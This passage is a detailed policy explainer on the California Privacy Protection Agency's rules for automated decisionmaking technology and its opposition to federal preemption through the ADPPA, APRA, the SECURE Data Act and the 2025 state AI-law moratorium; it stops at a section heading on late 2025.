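# The California Privacy Protection Agency's opposition to federal preemption of state privacy and AI rules

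## The agency, its rules on automated decisions, and what preemption means

The California Privacy Protection Agency is the state body that enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a 2018 law that gives residents rights over the personal information companies hold about them. The agency also writes regulations under the law, which now include rules for software that makes important decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. Since 2022 it has opposed a series of federal proposals that would override California's privacy and AI rules, though it does not object to having a national privacy law. In a letter of June 26, 2024 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, its executive director at the time, Ashkan Soltani, offered the agency's support for a federal law that set minimum protections and left states free to go further (California Privacy Protection Agency,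 2024). He opposed the bill then before the committee, the American Privacy Rights Act, because it sought to displace nearly every provision of the CCPA.

The agency's regulations and its power to enforce them rest on state law, so a broad enough federal override could remove both. Tom Kemp, by then executive director, raised this in a letter to the same committee on May 12, 2025, after a House budget draft proposed a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The letter singled out the rules on automated decisions as protections the ban would threaten (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). Late that year, Kemp objected to two further federal efforts. His objections appeared in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CalPrivacy Opposes New Federal Efforts to Block State Protections*, an announcement under the agency's new short name. Lawyers for employers saw the same risk. Akin Gump's client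 note, *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2025), began with a warning that President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 could affect the California rules.

### Origin and powers

California voters created the agency in 2020 by passing Proposition 24, a ballot initiative that also amended the CCPA. According to Kemp, nearly nine and a half million people voted for it. A five-member board of experts in privacy, technology and consumer rights governs the agency and adopts its regulations. The executive director signs most of its letters to Congress.

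Proposition 24 required the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decisions. The clause, quoted in an early board draft, calls for regulations on "access and opt-out rights" and requires companies to give people who ask "meaningful information about the logic involved." It leaves most of the detail open, so the board had to choose how much software to cover, and critics could argue that its early drafts exceeded its authority.

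The agency can also audit companies, with or without warning, and bring cases against them before an administrative judge. In July 2026 it began its first audit of a whole sector, examining how delivery, transportation and other gig platforms handle customers' and workers' data, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit*. Its fines vary widely. It fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million in the first published CCPA case to deal with job applicants and employees, according to Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025). A Virginia data broker agreed in 2026 to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

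The clause of Proposition 24 that matters most to the argument over federal law allows the state legislature to amend the CCPA only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy. Lawmakers can strengthen the act by ordinary vote, and they did so in September 2026 with SB 923, a deletion bill that the agency sponsored. People could already ask a company to delete what it had collected from them, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that they may now also ask it to delete what it has collected about them from others. Weakening the act would require the approval of California's voters. But the clause does not bind Congress, which can lower the act's protections without that approval. This is why Soltani and Kemp both described preemption as overriding the will of the voters.

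The agency repeatedly cites two other California protections in its objections. The Delete Act of 2023 lets people use a single request to tell every registered data broker to delete their data. Data brokers sell information about people with whom they have no direct dealings. A broker that cannot verify a request must still stop selling or sharing that person's data. The state's online platform for these requests is now live, and another 2026 law, AB 883, requires brokers to check it every 30 days instead of every 45.

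The other protection is the opt-out preference signal, a browser or device setting that opts a person out of the sale or sharing of her data on each site she visits. A site that detects the signal must apply the opt-out to that browser, and to her account too if she has logged in. On December 4, 2026, the agency opened a formal rulemaking on these signals. The proposal would name one existing signal, Global Privacy Control, as valid and require sites to honor a signal before they deploy trackers used to sell or share data, according to the agency's *CalPrivacy Releases Notice of Proposed Regulatory Action for Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS)* (2026). The public may comment until January 20, 2027.

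### How federal law can displace a state rule

Preemption means that valid federal law overrides state law, including laws that a state's voters wrote themselves. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. How much of a state's law is overridden depends on what Congress enacts. For example, California gives a company 45 days to answer a person who asks to see her data. Suppose Congress passed a privacy law with a limit of 60 days.

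If the federal law is a floor, California's shorter deadline remains in force because it protects people more. Soltani and Kemp both argued that federal privacy laws normally work this way, citing HIPAA, the health privacy statute, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial data. California has supplemented each with a stricter law. Soltani also cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which allows state laws on some subjects and preempts them on others.

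Under a ceiling, by contrast, the 45-day limit no longer applies. Congress usually creates a ceiling with an express clause that forbids states from keeping or adopting rules on the matters the federal act covers. A clause that bars only state rules that conflict with the act removes much less than one that bars every state rule on the same subjects, because the broader clause also removes state protections that Congress chose not to match.

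Congress may instead not specify whether a federal law overrides state law. A court can still find implied preemption, either because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state rule obstructs Congress's goals. In the invented case, a company can obey both by answering within 45 days, so a challenger would have to show that Congress meant 60 days as a settled balance between companies and consumers. Such cases are slow and hard to predict, and they require an existing federal law that the state rule conflicts with. A president can order federal lawyers to bring them, but an executive order does not by itself cancel a state statute.

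An AI moratorium bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a set number of years, and it need not replace those laws with federal rules. California's 45-day deadline would still apply to ordinary requests from people to see their data, but the state might be unable to enforce it for requests about automated decisions. The text Kemp opposed in May 2025 covered state regulation of "automated decision systems" as well as artificial intelligence, so it could apply to California's rules even though their final version does not mention AI.

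Finally, Congress can attach conditions to federal money. This is not strictly preemption, because a state can keep its law by turning down the money, but the pressure can be considerable. Congress raised the drinking age to 21 this way in 1984, by withholding part of the highway funds of any state that refused. A funding condition would leave the governor and the legislature, rather than the agency, to weigh the money against the agency's rules. Any change to the CCPA itself would also have to satisfy the amendment clause.

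### The final rules on automated decisions

The rules bind only companies that the CCPA covers. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a company is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

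The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) defines automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decisionmaking. A tool substantially replaces human decisionmaking when a company uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyze it alongside any other information relevant to the case, and have the authority to decide differently. Loan software would therefore still be ADMT if a clerk approved every score unread, but it would fall outside the ADMT rules if a loan officer studied the file and could overrule the software.

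This definition is fairly narrow. Colorado's law on the same subject, which also binds companies from January 1, 2027, extends to tools that only guide or assist a decision if they materially influence it. The California board narrowed its drafts before adoption, and Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations After Over a Year* lists the references to artificial intelligence among the deletions. In its replies to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency said the rules can still apply to AI because they depend on what a technology does with personal information.

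The duties arise only when a company uses ADMT for a "significant decision," meaning one that provides or denies:

- financial or lending services;
- housing;
- education enrollment or opportunities, including diplomas, suspension and expulsion;
- employment or contracting opportunities or compensation, from hiring and the assignment of work to promotion and dismissal;
- healthcare services.

Advertising is expressly outside the definition. Insurance is missing from the list as well, although Colorado includes it.

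A company that uses ADMT to make such decisions must give people a notice before or when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must state the specific purpose for using ADMT in plain language; a phrase like "to make a significant decision" is too vague. It must also explain what kinds of personal information affect the output, how the company uses that output, and what happens to people who opt out. The company may withhold trade secrets and details that would compromise security or help fraudsters.

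People then have a right to opt out, and a company that receives an opt-out after it has started processing must stop within 15 business days. Exceptions remove much of this right. For any kind of decision, a company need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. For hiring or admissions, it also need not offer one if it uses the tool solely to assess how well the person would perform at work or in the program, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers assigning work and pay. Lenders, landlords, hospitals, and employers that use ADMT to promote or dismiss people can avoid offering an opt-out only by providing the appeal.

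The right of access has no such exceptions for employers. Anyone subject to a significant decision by ADMT may ask what the company used the tool for, how the tool processed their information to reach its output, and what part the output played in the decision. The explanation must let them understand how the tool reached its result about them. The company may again withhold trade secrets and security details, and it may summarize if it has used the tool on the same person more than four times in a year.

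The agency first called for comments in February 2023 and formally proposed the regulations in November 2024, and its board adopted them on July 24, 2025, according to the rulemaking record, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*. California's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state agencies' regulations, approved the package on September 22, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the office's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Companies' duties under the part on automated decisionmaking technology start later, on January 1, 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date on November 20, 2026.

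A separate 2026 law, SB 947, amends the Labor Code to bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30. The agency's rules do not prohibit such decisions, but they give people notice, a qualified right to opt out, and an explanation.

### A rejected job applicant

For example, a woman applies online for a warehouse job with a large retailer. Software scores her application and rejects it because the score is below a cutoff, and no recruiter reads it. The software is ADMT and hiring is a significant decision, so all the duties above apply from January 1, 2027. They would not apply if a recruiter had read her application alongside the score and had the power to overrule it.

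The retailer had to tell her about the tool by the time it collected her application. It probably did not have to let her opt out, because of the hiring exception, but that exception is narrow. The regulations exclude from "performance at work," among other things, a person's interest in joining a union or finding another job. If the software also scored how likely she was to leave within a year, the retailer would have trouble showing that it used the tool solely to assess her performance. It would then have to let her either opt out or appeal to a human reviewer.

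After the rejection, she can use her right of access. If she sends the request on February 1, 2027, the retailer must acknowledge it within 10 business days and answer by March 18, 45 calendar days later. If the retailer notifies her and explains the delay, it may take until May 2. She should learn how the software turned her information into a score, what the score was, and whether anything else affected the decision. The retailer does not have to reconsider her. If the answer reveals a mistake, such as a job missing from her work history, she can ask for a correction under the CCPA's general rules.

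If the retailer had rejected her in December 2026, she could not yet have demanded this explanation. She could have asked for the personal information the company held on her, since the CCPA already covers job applicants. No other state's consumer privacy law applies to human resources, according to Privacy World. California's separate anti-discrimination rules on automated hiring tools would also have protected her, since they took effect on October 1, 2025, according to Akin Gump's note on Mondaq. The ADMT article does not expressly address a request made in 2027 about a rejection in 2026, so employers and applicants may well disagree about whether the company must answer it.

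If the retailer ignores her request, she can complain to the agency or the state attorney general. She cannot sue, because the CCPA allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. If a moratorium kept both offices from enforcing the ADMT rules, her right would remain in state law, but nobody could force the retailer to respond to her request.

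## Federal privacy bills that would replace California's law

Since 2022, members of Congress have proposed three broad privacy bills that would have replaced most of the CCPA with national rules. All three relied heavily on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection regulator, for enforcement. The California Privacy Protection Agency opposed all three, and none had become law by December 2026.

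### The board's vote in 2022

In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) by 53 votes to 2. Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, both Californians, voted against it. Eshoo had proposed an amendment to let states pass stronger laws. Every Californian on the committee voted for the amendment, but it failed. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) announced that its board voted unanimously on July 28 to oppose ADPPA and any other bill that sought to preempt the CCPA. The board also voted to support a federal framework that set a "true floor."

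These votes gave the staff standing instructions for later bills. Maureen Mahoney, the agency's deputy director for policy and legislation, said staff were to oppose any bill they believed posed a similar threat to Californians' protections (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting*, 2024).

ADPPA would have kept the agency open, and the committee's version named it as an enforcer of the new federal act. But Californians would have lost most of the CCPA and the power to add to it.

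The House never voted on ADPPA, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, had raised concerns about preemption. In February 2023, when the committee was expected to revive the bill, the agency joined Governor Newsom and Attorney General Rob Bonta in asking Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Attorney General Bonta, Governor Newsom and CPPA File Letter*. Soltani, then the agency's executive director, noted that California had added children's and reproductive privacy laws in the previous year. The bill could have prevented the legislature and voters from passing more such laws.

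### What the American Privacy Rights Act would have overridden

The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) appeared as a discussion draft in April 2024. Its sponsors were Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. The draft barred states from keeping or enforcing laws "covered by" its provisions, but it made exceptions for general consumer protection and civil rights laws, rules on data breach notices, and contract and tort law. States could also keep laws protecting the privacy of employees, students and patients.

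Mahoney told the board that the exceptions were narrow. The one for employees could still have mattered to someone like the rejected warehouse applicant, because California might have kept its ADMT rules for hiring while losing them for loans and housing.

Soltani sent the committee two letters about APRA. He wrote the first, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *American Privacy Rights Act Discussion Draft* (2024), on April 16, about a week after the draft came out. The second, the agency's *H.R. 8818, The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), formally opposed the introduced bill on June 26. The letters share much of their argument, but the bill had changed between them.

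Soltani's first specific objection in April was that the draft would remove the agency's authority, which was mostly right. The agency would have lost the CCPA provisions it enforces, most of its power to write regulations, and its audits and administrative cases. But APRA would have let state officers who enforce privacy laws sue under the federal act, so the agency could probably have brought some cases in federal court.

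The April draft let people send data brokers a single "Do Not Collect" request, which would have stopped brokers from gathering more data about them but let brokers keep and sell what they already had. It also capped some penalties at about $10,000 a year, while the Delete Act has no such cap. By June the sponsors had added a deletion request that reached all registered brokers, which Soltani credited to the Delete Act's influence. He still considered the bill weaker than the Delete Act. He pointed to California's rule on requests that a broker cannot verify, which helps when a broker holds location data under an advertising ID instead of a name. The Delete Act also requires brokers to disclose whether they hold data on children or reproductive health.

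Both letters objected that APRA's list of sensitive data omitted sexual orientation, union membership and immigration status. The omission mattered more because APRA also exempted inferences from public information. If a company guessed from a man's address and social media posts that he was gay, Soltani argued, APRA would not require it to disclose, correct or delete that guess unless it combined the guess with other covered data. The CCPA covers such inferences, according to a 2022 opinion by California's attorney general.

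The June letter added an objection about opt-out preference signals. APRA would have required companies to honor a global opt-out, but the FTC would have had years to settle the details. Soltani estimated that about a third of the US population could have gone without this protection in the meantime. Congress could have met this objection by keeping the state rules in force until the federal one was ready.

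He also criticized APRA's safe harbors. A company that followed FTC-approved guidelines would have been presumed to be complying with the law. Soltani wrote that this would prevent robust enforcement in some cases, which is somewhat too strong, since the FTC could have rebutted the presumption with evidence. His other point, made only in April, was better. He wrote that if the FTC approved different plans for different businesses, people might face hundreds of different procedures for getting their data deleted. That would have undercut the sponsors' argument that preemption would create one national standard.

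### Automated decisions in the two drafts

In his April letter, Soltani argued that APRA would undermine California's work on ADMT. He relied on draft regulations from March 2024, which went further than APRA by letting people opt out of having their personal information used to train ADMT. The board later dropped that right.

The letter did not mention that APRA had its own right to opt out of automated decisions. The April draft required a company to offer an opt-out if it used an algorithm to make or facilitate a decision about housing, employment, education, healthcare, insurance or credit. It also required large companies to assess whether their algorithms could cause harm. The draft was in some respects broader than the rules California eventually adopted, which do not cover insurance or tools that merely assist a human. APRA compared better with California's rules than Soltani suggested,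 although California could have strengthened those rules later if Congress had let it.

The sponsors removed both algorithm provisions, along with a ban on discriminatory uses of data, from the version they released on June 20. Soltani's letter six days later did not mention ADMT, and it referred to artificial intelligence only in arguing that Congress should strengthen independent watchdogs. He did not explain the change, but the earlier comparison no longer applied.

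The deletion also made the bill's effect on California harder to predict. APRA would have preempted state laws "covered by" its provisions, and a court would probably have had to decide whether that included California's ADMT rules. California could have argued that the rules survived because the bill no longer had any provisions specifically about automated decisions. A company could have replied that the rules governed the use of personal data, which the bill still covered.

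### What the board said in May 2024

The board discussed APRA on May 10, 2024, between the two letters, but did not vote on it. Mahoney said that unless the preemption language improved significantly, staff would oppose the bill under the authority the board had given them in 2022.

Two of the five members commented on the bill. Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, called it a "wolf in sheep's clothing," saying it sounded good on a first reading but had loopholes that would weaken California's standards. Jennifer Urban, the chair, agreed. She was glad staff already had authority to oppose the bill and hoped Congress would improve it enough for the agency to support it. The June letter was therefore a staff decision under a two-year-old board policy, and the chair had publicly endorsed it in advance.

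### What APRA offered, and how it ended

McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell argued that Americans needed one strong privacy standard wherever they lived. APRA would have given Californians some protection that the CCPA does not. The CCPA generally lets a company choose its purposes for using data, provided that it discloses them and they fit what people would reasonably expect. APRA would have prohibited a company from collecting or using data except as needed to provide what a person had asked for, or for a listed purpose such as preventing fraud.

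APRA would also have let people sue over many kinds of violations, not just data breaches, and Californians could still have claimed the damages the CCPA sets for breaches. In his two letters, Soltani did not weigh these gains against the losses he described.

People in states without a comprehensive privacy law had the most to gain from a federal one, which would have given them rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of targeted advertising. Mahoney counted about 18 states with comprehensive laws in May 2024, depending on how one counted. A federal minimum that states could exceed would have given people in the other states the same rights without reducing anyone else's. But sponsors needed votes from members who wanted a single standard, and preemption was one of the concessions they made to get those votes.

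Civil rights groups objected when APRA's sponsors cut its provisions on discrimination and algorithms, and House Republican leaders also opposed the bill. The committee canceled its vote on June 27, the day after Soltani's second letter. Given that much opposition in Washington, his letter probably made little difference. APRA never reached the House floor and expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

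### The SECURE Data Act

On April 21, 2026, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or SECURE Data Act. His eight cosponsors were all Republicans, including Jay Obernolte of California. Section 15 would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to" the act's provisions, and it lists no exceptions.

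This wording is broader than APRA's. In 1993 the Supreme Court read a clause about federal rules "covering" a subject as narrower than one about laws that relate to it. Kemp, 16 state attorneys general and Hawaii's consumer protection office signed a letter dated June 2, 2026, *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act*, which quotes the Court's description of "related to" clauses as "deliberately expansive." The signers warned that companies could use the bill's clause against data broker registries, breach notification laws, and laws that hide the home addresses of judges and police officers. Courts do limit such clauses. In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), which the letter also cites, the Supreme Court let a state-law claim over a towed car proceed, but the clause in that case contained an extra limit that Section 15 lacks.

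The bill could also leave some companies with no privacy rules. It generally applies to companies that have at least $25 million in revenue and handle data on more than 200,000 people a year. The threshold is 100,000 people for companies that earn at least a quarter of their revenue from selling data. A retailer with $50 million in revenue and data on 60,000 customers would fall under the CCPA because of its revenue, but not under the federal bill. If a court held that Section 15 displaced the CCPA for that retailer too, its customers would lose their California rights without gaining federal ones.

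Kemp set out the agency's own objections on April 27 in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026). The bill has no equivalent of California's deletion platform, which more than 280,000 people had used by then. It would create a federal registry of data brokers, but people would have to contact each broker separately. A company that obtained someone's data from a third party could also answer a deletion request by opting that person out of most uses of the data instead of erasing it, a weakness Kemp did not mention.

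Twelve states require companies to honor opt-out preference signals, but the bill would only have the Commerce Department study them for three years. APRA had included a requirement, so this bill is weaker on that point. Kemp also objected that the bill sets no limit on how long companies may keep data and does not require them to assess the risks of using it.

Kemp overstated some of his criticisms. He wrote that the bill's definition of sensitive data left out genetic data, but it includes genetic data that a company processes to identify a specific person. He was right that the definition omits union membership, Social Security numbers and the contents of messages. Unlike APRA's, it includes sexual orientation and immigration status. The bill would also require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, whereas the CCPA generally gives people only a right to limit its use.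 Kemp also wrote that companies could charge for or ignore more than two requests a year, but that limit applies separately to each right, so a person could make two free requests for access and two for deletion.

Kemp's strongest argument was about enforcement. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the act, which would shut out the agency. They would have to give a company 45 days' notice, and a company that fixed the problem in that time would have committed no violation. The states' letter adds that attorneys general could not seek civil penalties. Kemp cited the agency's action against a broker that sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease. Under the bill, such a broker could avoid a fine by stopping the sales once it received notice.

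### Automated decisions under the SECURE Data Act

Kemp's April letter did not discuss automated decisions, even though companies' duties for automated decision-making technology were due to start eight months later. The states' June letter did, and its signers objected that people would lose the right to opt out if a human took any part, "however slight," at any stage.

The bill's text supports this reading. It would let people opt out of automated decisions made with "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention." A landlord could argue under the federal bill, but not under California's rules, that having a clerk approve every software score without reading it counted as human involvement. The bill also covers only decisions to deny healthcare, rental housing or employment, not decisions about lending or education. Companies would have to tell people before using an automated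 process, but the bill's provisions on automated decisions do not require them to explain afterward how the software reached its result.

The warehouse applicant would probably get no protection from the federal bill. It lists employment among the decisions it covers, but it excludes people acting "in a commercial or employment context" and exempts data about job applicants. It is less clear whether she would keep her California rights. The state could argue that its hiring rules do not relate to an act that leaves out applicants' data, but the retailer could cite the act's reference to employment decisions to argue that they do. APRA's exception for employee privacy laws would have made California's position much easier to defend.

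### The supporters' case and the bill's status

A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on June 3, 2026. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) pictured four witnesses. Three came from a software trade group, a state chamber of commerce and a law firm, and the fourth, Caitriona Fitzgerald, represented the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, said the country was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate. More than 100 state and local chambers of commerce had urged Congress to advance the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing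 Federal Privacy Bill* (2026).

The US Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* cited the agency's newly finalized regulations on automated decisionmaking technology in its case for preemption, which criticized the patchwork of state laws. It also presented the bill as a consensus approach that more than 2,500 state lawmakers from both parties had supported.

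That description fits many states better than California. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency*, which favors the bill, found that it would not be a radical change for many states, but called California an exception because the state protects employees and job applicants. Supporters at the hearing counted 22 states with privacy laws. People in the other 28 would gain new rights, as they would have under APRA, but unlike APRA, this bill would not give them a right to sue. According to IAPP's *SECURE Data Act*, the drafters respond that the state laws they used as a model do not provide that right either. But because the federal bill has its own section on data security, Californians might lose even the CCPA's right to sue over data breaches.

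The bill had not become law by December 2026. In June, LegiScan's *Comments* page listed it as referred to the House Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees.

The SECURE Data Act exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and has a companion bill, the GUARD Financial Data Act, according to Maynard Nexsen's *The SECURE Data Act*. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* reported that Congress was considering a major rewrite of financial privacy law that would give consumers stronger rights over their data. If the rewrite also preempted state law, it could displace California's stricter financial privacy act.

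## The moratorium on state AI laws and the attempts that followed

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium in their budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Unlike the federal privacy bills, which offered people some new rights in place of the state ones they would lose, the moratorium offered no replacement. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, but the Senate removed the moratorium on July 1. In December President Trump turned to an executive order instead, and in 2026 members of Congress drafted narrower bills.

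### What the House text covered

The moratorium was in section 43201 of the budget bill. As Congress published it, the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bar applied whether or not a state took federal money. It covered both existing and new laws but blocked only their enforcement, so California could have kept its rules and adopted more.

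Subsection (d) defined an automated decision system as a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence." The process had to issue a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making."

California defines automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as tools that replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking. Almost all of these tools would also have met the moratorium's broader definition, which included tools that only influence a decision. California's board left such tools out of its final rules, but that would not have protected the rules from the moratorium.

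The moratorium may not have covered software that follows rules written by hand. If an employer's software rejected every applicant without a forklift license, for example, California could have argued that the software was not "derived from" machine learning or data analytics and that the state could still regulate it. The civil rights lawyer David Brody (2025) argued in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that "data analytics" includes nearly everything a computer does, in which case the moratorium would have covered this software too. Even if he was wrong, the agency could have enforced its rules against only the crudest tools.

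### Whether an exception would have saved California's rules

The House text exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. This would not have helped, because the agency and the state attorney general enforce the CCPA through fines and civil penalties. The other exception protected a state law only if it met three conditions:

1. Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or automated decision systems, or to make them easier to adopt.
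2. It placed no substantive requirement on them, including on data handling or documentation, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a generally applicable law treated comparable systems the same way.
3. It charged no fee or bond, unless the charge was reasonable and treated comparable systems the same way.

California's rules fail the first condition because they exist to protect people from automated decisions rather than to help companies automate. They probably fail the second as well, because although the CCPA as a whole is generally applicable, the duties to give notice, offer an opt-out and explain a result arise only when a decision is automated. The rules meet the third condition because they impose no fee.

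The House text joined the conditions with "and," so a law had to meet all of them to be exempt. Brody pointed out that hardly any law could, because the first condition requires special treatment of technology and the second requires equal treatment. A court could not easily have fixed this by reading "and" as "or," because nearly every state law would then have been exempt for not charging a fee, and the moratorium would have had almost no effect. The House text would therefore have frozen enforcement of almost all of the ADMT rules.

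Brody went further and argued that the moratorium would have eliminated all the privacy laws that the agency enforces. That is less certain, because a court could have held that some of them, such as the Delete Act, do not regulate automated decision systems. The Delete Act lets people have their data deleted whether or not any software has scored them. Brody expected such questions to take five to ten years of litigation, which could have lasted through much of the moratorium.

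Trump signed the budget bill on July 4, 2025. If it had still contained the House moratorium, neither the agency nor the attorney general could have made the retailer explain its decision to the rejected warehouse applicant until July 2035.

She might also have lost her claims under California's anti-discrimination law. Brody read "enforce" to include state courts deciding private lawsuits, and he cited *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court applied constitutional limits to a private defamation suit. An anti-discrimination law treats human and automated hiring alike, so it has a good chance of meeting the second condition but would still fail the first. She could still have used federal civil rights law, since the moratorium applied only to state and local law.

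### The agency's letter of May 12

Tom Kemp, the agency's executive director, wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee ten days before the House vote, when the moratorium was still a committee draft. House Republicans later added the reference to interstate commerce and the exemption for criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, but neither change addressed his objections.

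Much of the California Privacy Protection Agency's letter repeated the arguments for state authority that the agency had made against the privacy bills. Its new objection was that the moratorium was "not germane to the budget." This was a practical problem for the sponsors because they were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if they don't affect the budget or if their effect on it is merely incidental to a policy goal. The House moratorium neither raised nor spent money, and the accompanying $500 million was for the Commerce Department's own computers.

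### How the Senate tied the moratorium to broadband money

Senate Republicans rewrote the provision in June to tie it to spending. Their text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet service, and made a state's eligibility depend on pausing its AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

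Kemp and six attorneys general, from California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont, responded in the agency's June 23, 2025 letter to Senate leaders. They described the Senate text as a prohibition on all states, without mentioning the funding condition. But they said they would oppose any proposal that unduly constrained states, whether through direct preemption or conditions on federal funds.

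The signers added an objection that Kemp had not made in May. They wrote that Congress very rarely preempts state action where there is no "corresponding federal law," and that the moratorium would leave a vacuum that benefited AI developers. The text supports the claim of a vacuum, because neither chamber's version gave people any right to notice, an opt-out or an explanation. The April 2024 draft of the American Privacy Rights Act had at least included its own opt-out from automated decisions. The signers also warned of harms at work, such as automated tools revealing that an employee was pregnant or helping an employer monitor union activity.

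Two days after the letter, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a revised version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause." He said it was voluntary and affected only states that wanted a share of the new $500 million. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quoted the two subsections that imposed the pause. One withheld money from any state that did not comply, and the other barred a state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years if it received funds "made available under this section" after the bill became law.

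The dispute was over the word "section." The Center for American Progress argued that it meant the whole BEAD statute, so a state could lose its share of the original $42.45 billion as well as the new money. The revised text also let the Commerce Department take back grants from states that broke the pause, and required every state in the program to certify that it was complying. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that the full amount was at stake. Under that reading, California would risk its entire broadband allocation, rather than just a small grant, if it kept enforcing its ADMT rules.

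Lawyers at LawAI, a legal research institute, raised a second problem with calling the pause voluntary. They argued that the text read as a prohibition on states that met its criteria, and that private parties could probably enforce it in court. If California had accepted the money, a retailer under investigation could have argued that the agency no longer had the power to pursue it.

The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, first approved Cruz's revision, then told him on June 26 that it might break the rules. A new draft the next day addressed most of the Center for American Progress's concerns about the older broadband money, though the group still had doubts about one phrase. Cruz and Cantwell were still arguing over the $42.45 billion on June 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

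### The sponsors' case and the 99–1 vote

Supporters wanted to spare companies a growing patchwork of state AI and privacy laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws" by creating a single national standard, which he said the country needed to stay ahead of its adversaries. The Senate Commerce Committee collected endorsements in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, including one from the conservative Club for Growth, which said states like California and Colorado "shouldn't regulate AI to death."

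A company that hires in many states would have benefited from having fewer rules to follow. But Lutnick was wrong about the national standard, because the bill did not contain one. The moratorium might have given Congress time to write one, but the bill did not require it to, and a company could have spent the ten years under no specific rules.

Several Republicans objected too. Some thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some worried about losing broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was concerned about the moratorium's effect on state laws on consumer privacy and children's online safety. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, but the deal collapsed, according to Inside Privacy. Blackburn then joined Cantwell,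 Susan Collins and Ed Markey in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1.

The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after his deal failed, and Cantwell said afterward that the vote would let senators work together on a federal AI framework. The agency also seems to deserve little credit for the result. Inside Privacy listed 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents, and the governors probably had more influence over Republican senators than a California regulator did.

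### A hearing and a defense bill in late 2025

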